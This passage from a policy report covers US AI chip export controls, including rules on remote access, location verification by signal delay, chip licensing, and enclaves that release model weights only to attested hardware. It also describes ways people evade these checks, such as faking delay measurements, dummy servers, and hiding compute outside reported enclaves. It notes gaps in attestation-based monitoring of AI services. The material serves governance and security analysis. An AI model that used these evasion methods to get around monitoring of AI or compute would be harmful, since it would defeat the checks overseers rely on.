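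The older test looks at a customer's share of the data centre and the new one at an absolute amount, so they can give different answers. In these examples, a single Chinese company rents H100s:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the company rents | Share | TPP | 2023 control, as Commerce now reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Applies | Does not apply |
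| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 31.7 million | Does not apply | Applies |
| 20,000 | 700 | 3.5% | 11.1 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Commerce has a reasonable argument about the most extreme cases. "For" is a broader word than "to", and building a data centre and filling it with chips for one Chinese tenant is not very different from selling the chips to that tenant. Commerce had also reminded exporters on 31 May, in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the 2023 requirement was still in force.

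But that guidance covered exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China and did not mention renting. It also said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". An operator accused of breaking the law before November could cite this passage and the 2009 advice.

Commerce's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, also fits poorly with its position. WilmerHale observes that Commerce had lobbied for the bill, apparently assuming it needed a change in the law. Supporters in Congress made the same assumption. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. The advocacy group FDD Action argued in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*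 (2026), that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access.

The rule's legal basis is strongest for future shipments. Commerce is attaching a condition to the export of a physical chip, and Carnegie had concluded in May that Commerce already had the power to set such conditions but had not used it. The legal basis for the licences for existing data centres is more doubtful, since nothing is crossing a border. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Punishing companies for past rentals looks hardest to justify, because they were following Commerce's published advice.

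A court may not settle any of this for a long time. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which Commerce draws its authority, exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Companies also have reasons to avoid a legal fight, since they depend on Commerce for future licences and penalties can be large even for those who come forward. Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million after voluntarily disclosing that it had shipped sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence.

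### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives has passed versions of this bill twice. The first, in September 2024, went no further, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*. Lawler introduced the current version in April 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor a Senate version. The bill had not become law when Commerce issued its rule. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

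The two texts differ mainly in which cloud services they include. The Senate's covers infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and installs its own software. IAPS considers this too narrow because a Chinese developer could instead use platform as a service, in which the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only data and settings. IAPS recommends adding platform as a service to the text.

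The House text's broader definition also appears to cover software as a service, meaning finished applications used over the internet, such as chatbots. Commerce could therefore use the power to decide which foreigners may use American AI models. IAPS does not reject the idea but wants Congress to set limits. It argues that explicit rules would be better than stretching older powers, as Commerce arguably did when it restricted two Claude models in June 2026.

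Either version would give Commerce a firmer legal basis for controlling access to rented chips. According to IAPS, the Senate's definition of remote access depends on who the user is and what they use, not where the chips are, so Commerce could probably apply it to data centres in the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally abolished a much broader system that never operated. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into tiers. Close allies could import chips fairly freely, more than a hundred other countries faced limits, and countries under arms embargoes remained shut out.

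According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the limits would have let each country in the middle tier, which ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country that aligned its own chip controls with American ones could have imported up to twice as much. Each customer could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP per year without a licence, more than double the November threshold.

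Cloud companies could build beyond the country limits if the US government approved them as "validated end users". Approval came with conditions on where they put their chips and how they protected them. An approved company from an allied country could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the allied group. BIS's published conditions also required companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Other conditions covered the storage of model weights and customers who fine-tuned or ran models on rented chips.

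The Diffusion Rule also created the first US export control specifically for model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of a covered model to data centres in many countries.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that chipmakers had complained the limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission also objected to the second-tier status of some EU members. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120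 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI.

The November rule avoids much of this resentment by restricting particular customers instead of rationing whole countries, although the five countries that now need licences may see little difference between the two. A Swiss university can again buy as many chips as it can afford, but its suppliers may have to ask who uses the chips.

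The rescission also removed the control on model weights and the special approval scheme for data centres, which imposed security conditions. The remote-access rule does not directly replace either. A foreign data centre must now find out whether its customers have Chinese owners, but these checks do not prevent the theft of an American developer's weights stored there.

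## Location checks and licences built into AI chips

The remote-access rule relies on paperwork, which cannot show that a chip is still in the data centre that bought it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggling usually begins with a legal import into Malaysia or another permitted country. A shell company then relabels the chips, sends them on to China and disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

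Inspectors can visit a data centre to check that the chips are there, but smugglers can deceive them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the men allegedly put out dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of the real ones, which were already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

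Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had secretly moved the chips to Shenzhen would struggle to meet that deadline. Avellar and Grunewald think honest owners could comply, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year.

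Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers that they suspected were bound for China. This works for a few suspicious shipments, but location verification is meant to check every chip repeatedly, without anyone having to visit it.

### Measuring distance by delay

Each recent AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and records how long the reply took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

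No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

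Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, and about 26 over ordinary fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. Leaving a small computer in Singapore to pass the challenge on to the chip wouldn't help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to go to Shenzhen and back.

The same reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Jakarta, Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,500 km. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them, but they still give a region rather than a street address. The task is harder near borders. The Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 km from Taipei, so a chip in Taipei would have to reply to a local server in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule Fuzhou out. Each millisecond the chip takes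 to sign its reply adds 150 km to its apparent distance.

A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be busy or the operator may have added delay on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could make a chip seem nearer by using private fibre and other fast links. This can work if the checker assumes typical internet speeds to get a more precise location, but not if it assumes the speed of light, which no cable can exceed. An evader could also take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and use it to answer from another machine.

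The method also fails while a chip is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, when much of the smuggling happens. A smuggler can avoid the check by never connecting the chip to the landmark servers. To notice chips that had never connected, the authorities would need a register of where each chip should be.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to location verification. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that it would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate more, with up to $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also report that a prototype they call rudimentary worked on Nvidia's H100, but they don't give its accuracy.

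### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia showed its location software privately in 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service that also monitors chips' temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

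On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits, and that the service is installed on more than 100,000 chips. That figure does not show how many chips have had their locations audited. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

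Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, which it has tried before. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* recounts Huang's testimony about a visit to a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. The visitors were not allowed to open certain boxes, and Nvidia suspended shipments.

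According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the software can verify a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but cannot confirm that they are genuine. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware, since the prototype on the H100 relied on the chip's ability to sign.

The other weakness is that the delay measurement may be open to tampering. The customer installs the software on its own computers, and CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* reports that the software collects network delay along with other readings and sends them to Nvidia under the chip's signature. If the customer's computer measures the delay, a dishonest customer may be able to change the number before the chip signs it. The customer could not do this if Nvidia's server measured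 the delay, but Nvidia's introduction does not explain which one does.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

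Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, is a reasonable guide to the final version, because Eastland's sources described the final changes as minimal. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt, and chips already installed abroad appear to be outside the requirement until someone moves or transfers them.

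Signals from the chip are only one of the permitted mechanisms, though newspapers often describe this as a tracking law. Commerce could instead accept periodic inspections, or periodic statements from an American company that it still controls all the chips. It could also approve any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

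*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Signals from the chip are harder to fake, and according to Infobae, a September report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they are also the cheapest option.

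Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Without one, it would struggle to notice chips that never respond to location checks. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that Commerce would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That might be enough to write the rules and read reports from companies, but not to inspect many data centres.

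### Chips that need a permit to run

The Act would help Commerce find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Under a proposal called offline licensing, the chip would slow down or stop by itself.

The manufacturer would build the licensing body's public key into the chip, along with a counter that survives a loss of power. The licensing body would issue a permit, a signed file that names the chip and allows it a certain number of hours or operations. The chip would check the signature, run at full power and count down. When the permit ran out, the chip would drop to a fraction of its speed until the owner loaded a new one. The system is "offline" because someone can bring the file on a memory stick, without connecting the chip to a network. Disconnecting the chip, which defeats a location check, would not extend the permit.

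The length of the permit involves a trade-off. Suppose a smuggler takes 1,000 H100s just after they receive 90-day permits. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations before the permits expired, nearly enough to train DeepSeek-V3. With seven-day permits, they could perform less than a tenth as many. But honest owners would then need a new permit every week, and a strike or cyberattack at the licensing body could halt their machines within days.

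A chip's owner could also try to install older software that does not check for a permit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have some protection against such rollbacks, but that this protection is probably not secure enough, so the method might need new chips.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae reports that he now intends to introduce a licensing proposal in 2027.

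### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A permit can control only whether a chip runs. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design for also controlling what it runs. It would put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor would monitor the data going in and out and could block any operation that broke a rule. For instance, it could stop chips from joining a cluster above a certain size, or keep a signed record of a training run for inspectors. It is "flexible" because the parties could agree to change the rules after the chips had left the factory.

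A FlexHEG could also run location checks, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a strong FlexHEG would make them unnecessary, because its rules would apply wherever the chip was. A strong FlexHEG would need a casing that can withstand an owner with a laboratory and years to work on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software location checks feasible in the near term, but finds that hardware versions with strong tamper resistance still need research and development.

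| Tool | What it can establish | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Which chip is answering | Built into current Nvidia data-centre chips |
| Delay measurement | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Working software, including a prototype on the H100 |
| Offline licence | Whether the licensing body has approved the chip | Proposal; may need new chips |
| FlexHEG | Whether the chip is following agreed rules | Design |

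Location checks and licences don't identify the person using the chip. If a Chinese company rents an H100 in Malaysia over the internet, a location check will place the chip in Malaysia, and its licence may be valid. Location checks can show that a company like Megaspeed is renting out its chips rather than smuggling them, but the authorities need customer records to find out who rents them.

### Backdoors and off-switches

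In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which is strong evidence that location checks are feasible.

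The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that smugglers supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument about large clusters, but it is weak for small shipments because they involve far fewer chips.

A more serious objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. American critics worry about hackers as well as governments, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities. The US government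 tried to build official access into hardware in the 1990s, when it promoted an encryption device called the Clipper chip and kept a spare key to each one. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users disable the spare key and still use the encryption, which blocked the government's access but did not open the device to outsiders.

Nvidia responds that its monitoring software can only read data and that anyone can inspect the source code. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location is a small change. Huizenga's text also states that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

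These replies are fairly convincing for location checks. A chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough location but not its owner's data, and the server cannot use the exchange to turn the chip off. The replies do not work for licensing, because a licensing system is meant to be able to stop the chip. Anyone who stole the licensing body's private key could issue licences to smugglers, and a government that controlled the key could shut down a foreign hospital's computers by refusing to renew their licences.

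A foreign buyer also has reason to doubt that Washington will stop at location checks. The Act does not direct Commerce to require an off-switch, but it does not forbid one. Foster plans to follow it with a bill that would make chips depend on a licence.

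## Enclaves that release model weights only to verified hardware

Location checks and permits apply to the chip and don't protect the model running on it. Suppose a hospital in Milan wants to run an American developer's model on its own servers, so that patient records never leave the building. The developer would ordinarily have to hand over the weights. Encryption protects the weights on a disk, but the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and an administrator of an ordinary server can read whatever is in memory. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are too slow for large models.

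An enclave encrypts its own memory with keys that stay inside the hardware, so the administrator and the operating system can read only scrambled data. Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, and its use confidential computing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, is a detailed public design for running a model this way. The design involves three parties that need not trust each other: the model's owner, the user whose data goes in, and the operator of the machines. In Milan, the hospital is both user and operator.

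Nvidia's 2026 reference architecture, a blueprint for customers' own data centres, is a commercial form of the same idea. It compares three ways to supply a model. An API protects the developer's model, open weights protect the customer's data, and an enclave is meant to protect both.

### From encrypted file to running model

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists twelve steps, which come down to six:

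1. The developer builds the program that will run the model, encrypts the weights and sends both to Milan. The decryption key goes to a key service somewhere else.
2. The hospital starts the server in a protected mode. The processor creates an encrypted virtual machine, and the AI chip turns off the debugging tools that could expose its memory.
3. The processor and the AI chip each measure their software, which means computing a hash of what they have loaded. Each signs the result with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
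4. A verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It refuses if it finds unexpected software or a disabled security feature.
5. The key service sends the decryption key to the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and starts answering questions.

Two details stop the hospital's staff from cheating. First, as in a location check, the signed report must include a new random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old report. Second, the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public key in the report. The key service uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key before sending it. Only the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave, can undo this encryption, so anyone who intercepts the reply in step 5 cannot use it.

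Each step depends on someone:

| Step | Whom the others have to trust | For what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the program | Whoever builds it | Adding no code that leaks the weights or the users' questions |
| 2. Starting in protected mode | The makers of the processor and the AI chip | Isolation without serious flaws |
| 3. Signing the measurements | The same manufacturers | Keeping their signing keys secret |
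| 4. Comparing the values | Whoever maintains the approved list | Removing versions with known flaws |
| 5. Releasing the key | The key service's administrators | Following the agreed policy |
| 6. Running the model | The operator | Keeping the machine switched on |

On an ordinary server, the model's owner has to trust the operator with everything. With an enclave, according to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the program, but should not be able to read the model.

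The hospital may suspect that a program built by the developer secretly sends out patient records, and the developer may suspect that one built by the hospital copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend showing the source code to everyone and using a build process that always produces an identical file, so that each party can build its own copy and check that it matches the one in use. The program can be a fairly simple loader that contains no secrets, because the model's design arrives encrypted along with the weights. AI companies therefore don't have to publish the software that runs their models, which few will want to do.

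The approved list needs constant updating. If researchers find a flaw in an old version of the program and nobody removes that version from the list, an attacker can run it, pass every check, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

### Who keeps the key

The key service can run in one of three places. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key system, which can already check enclaves. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and request the key without using an enclave, and the cloud company could technically do the same. Running the key service on the developer's own machines removes this risk, but the developer must then write software that checks attestation reports correctly, and a mistake in that software could release the key to a fake enclave. The key service can also run inside an enclave, so that no person holds the key. This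 option is the safest but the hardest to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested version in which Fortanix, an outside security company, supplies both the software that checks the reports and the software that releases keys. This gives the developer and the customer an intermediary that belongs to neither, but Nvidia lists a compromised key administrator among the things its architecture does not protect against.

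Nvidia also has more than one role in the chain. It makes the AI chip, puts the signing key into it and, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, runs a service that checks the chip's report against known good values. This keeps the system simple for developers who trust Nvidia, but those who don't gain little from a referee, because the referee also relies on Nvidia's certificates.

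### Two ways to include the AI chip

Enclaves began as a feature of ordinary processors, but large models run mostly on separate AI chips. An enclave that covered only the processor would have to send the decrypted weights to a chip outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions.

With native support, the AI chip has its own enclave. The chip encrypts what it sends, keeps decrypted data in its private memory and signs its own reports. In the strictest version, only the AI chip can obtain the key, and the processor passes along encrypted data it cannot read. In the other version, the processor also has an enclave, which decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to the AI chip through a secure channel. Nvidia's architecture uses the second version, with a processor from Intel or AMD.

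For AI chips without such features, the alternative is a bridge, in which the processor's enclave takes exclusive control of the AI chip. This is done either with hardware that blocks all other programs from reaching the chip or by treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave. Data then travels unencrypted between the enclave and the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight". Treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave also adds an operating system in which attackers can look for flaws.

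The bridge may be good enough in a developer's own data centre, where guards control who can approach the machines and the main worry is an intruder on the network. It is a poor choice for Milan, where the developer wants to protect the weights from the people who have access to the cables. Most governance uses therefore need native support, which limits them to recent chips. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations have native support.

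### What protection costs

Early users had to accept a noticeable loss of speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two small open-weight models on a single H100 with protection on and off. With protection on, users waited 21 to 28 percent longer for an answer, and total output fell by 15 percent for one model and 17 percent for the other. (The paper gives larger figures, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because it divides by the slower speed.)

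Newer chips and better software have reduced the loss. Nvidia tested a model with 397 billion parameters on its B300 and lost between 1.0 and 7.5 percent of output, depending on how long the requests were and how many arrived at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3 percent on the B200 in a well-configured system. Both Nvidia and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, have a commercial interest in the technology.

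| Chip | Task | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Serving small models | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B300 | Serving a 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
| Four B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Serving the same model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, unmodified software | Serving | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
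| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the basic multiplication in language models ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed on a B300. The delay comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the AI chip, and between AI chips. The table shows a loss of more than a third because standard software makes many small transfers and waits for each one. Asad and Grunseid removed almost all of that loss by combining the transfers and running some in the background. Training slows down more because the chips must constantly exchange updates.

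Model size may be a bigger problem than speed. Nvidia's Blackwell servers can protect up to eight chips together. Each B200 chip has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have 1,464 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters fits, but one with two trillion does not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion parameters. Spreading a model over several servers is awkward because protected mode blocks the direct transfers between machines that normally make this fast. Nvidia's next design, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack.

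### Placing a model abroad

Google was an early seller of this arrangement. In April 2025, IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* reported that Google would offer its Gemini models in customers' own data centres, on Blackwell servers with confidential computing. The offer was for organisations that must keep medical, financial or classified records on their own premises.

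A developer can use an enclave to require that model weights open only on approved hardware running an approved program. This is close to structured access on a machine that the user controls, which Shevlane called an uphill struggle. The developer's requirement also partly replaces the security conditions for foreign data centres that ended along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

But enclaves support only one of Shevlane's two sets of controls, the one against copying and retraining. They do not stop harmful use, and they can make it harder to notice, because the developer in Nvidia's design sees neither questions nor answers. The developer would normally be able to spot a customer asking for help with a cyberattack, but now has to build a filter into the program in advance and hope that it works. The developer also cannot tell whether a customer is collecting millions of answers to train an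 imitation, unless the program counts them.

A government could license access to a model by requiring its developer to release keys only to sites on an approved list. An unlicensed site could not open the encrypted file even if it obtained a copy. This control is narrower than the chip permits in the previous section, because a site refused a key would lose access to one developer's model but could still use its computers, including to run any open-weight model. Refusing a key to a hospital would therefore do less harm than disabling its chips.

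Withdrawing a key is less effective than refusing it. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so once the weights are in the enclave's memory, the model keeps running until someone restarts it. A developer could write the program to request a new key every week and erase the weights if none arrived. But the model would then also stop if the key service failed, which is the same trade-off as with short chip permits.

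A signed report identifies the chip but not its location. If someone moved the Milan server to another country and reconnected it, the report would look the same, so a site licence also needs a location check.

### Monitoring without reading conversations

Confidential computing hides a data centre's work even from its owner, so an inspector could not rely on the owner's records of that work. Attestation could give the inspector some of the missing information, and Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it could do so without exposing users' conversations. Gloria Z wrote the essay as a technical governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed a treaty restricting AI development, but the essay does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view.

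Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a company called Tinfoil have already built AI services that use enclaves to keep conversations private, even from the company running the service. Before sending anything, the user's app checks a signed report to confirm which software is running on the server. Outsiders can inspect that software to see whether it stores conversations.

An auditor could use the same check to confirm that the software follows other rules, such as passing every question through a safety filter, recording how much computing each answer used, or requiring a proof of age issued by a third party. The auditor would examine the program and the signed reports without seeing any conversations. If this works, a government could have both private AI services and controls on misuse. Gloria Z also expects companies to pay for much of the technology, since customers want privacy anyway.

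The same method could protect people from the authorities. An outside group could use it to check that a government's AI system was not carrying out surveillance. If a law required the program to forward certain conversations to the police, anyone who could read the published code would find out, though they might still have no other service to use.

Checking which model is running is harder than checking the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's loader can run many different models, and its measurement is the same for all of them. A regulator who has approved one model therefore needs the program to hash the weights too and include the result in its report. Even slight retraining changes the hash, so the regulator would learn that the model had changed but not whether the developer had corrected a spelling problem or removed the safeguards.

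The measurement can also leave out settings that affect security. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that unmeasured settings were an important source of weaknesses. A program could pass the check even though one of these settings had turned off its safety filter.

Automatic filters make mistakes that someone has to deal with. A service that handles 10 million questions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand has 10,000 daily false alarms. Gloria Z suggests sending flagged conversations to a second private AI system with its own privacy rules. That would settle many questions, such as whether to refuse a request. It would not help when the right response is to warn the police about a particular person, because a human has to see at least part of the conversation.

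The largest gap, which Gloria Z acknowledges, is machines that send no reports. A signed report describes one enclave. The operator can start another on the same server, with different software, and the first enclave cannot detect it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator conceals 1 percent of that capacity. The concealed chips could perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of maximum speed, it would take about 290 days. An inspector would have to compare the reports with the building's electricity use and network traffic, and might well miss a discrepancy of 1 percent.

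The argument is therefore convincing for a regulator who wants to know whether a company's declared service follows a simple rule, especially if the regulator can also visit the building. It is much weaker for a treaty between rival states, because each state needs to know what else its rivals are running, which attestation doesn't reveal.

### The manufacturer and the owner

Every signed report depends on a few manufacturers. Anyone who controls their master keys can certify a false chip key and use it to sign a report about any software, without owning a real chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, which matters little to an American developer who wants to protect weights in Milan. But a Chinese inspector would have good reason to doubt a report that depends on keys the US government might be able to obtain. Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology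 to accept, and proposes dividing trust among several parties and using openly published chip designs, such as OpenTitan.

Researchers have also broken attestation on machines to which they had physical access. Nvidia's threat model lists physical attacks among the things that confidential computing does not protect against, along with side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of operations. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, repeats a vendor's statement that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which Nvidia's threat model contradicts.

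This exclusion matters most when the model is on the customer's premises, which is the situation Nvidia's architecture is designed for. The enclave protects well against a dishonest system administrator in Milan or a hacker who breaks into the hospital's network, but much less against the hospital itself or a government that can enter the building with a laboratory team.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make such attacks uneconomic rather than impossible. That is sensible for payroll data, but when weights cost billions of dollars to produce, stealing them can be worth buying expensive equipment and ruining many servers. Cameras and locked cages help only if someone other than the attacker controls them. A cautious developer would therefore put its most capable models only in buildings run by people it trusts, which removes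 part of the reason for having an enclave.

An attacker can also copy the encrypted file and wait for a way to decrypt it. This concern grew in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Weights lose much of their commercial value within a few years as better models appear, so a thief who had to wait that long would usually gain little. But a model that could help design a pathogen would remain dangerous for longer.

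### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, treats enclaves as one part of a wider security scheme. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop state-backed groups, and Level 5 the most capable states. The report recommends Levels 4 and 5 for models with dangerous abilities.

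The report's urgent measures included using confidential computing, keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. According to RAND (2024), none of these measures was in wide use, but laboratories could introduce all of them within a year.

At levels 4 and 5, the report strongly recommends enclaves wherever they are available, and it sets stricter conditions than Nvidia's commercial design does. The enclave must resist physical attack. It must also create and store the weights' encryption key itself, which rules out a key service run by the cloud company or a separate firm. Auditors must confirm that the program cannot leak the weights. For models at these levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to keep the weights in enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access. Otherwise a thief can bypass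 the enclave by stealing an unencrypted copy from the developer's headquarters.

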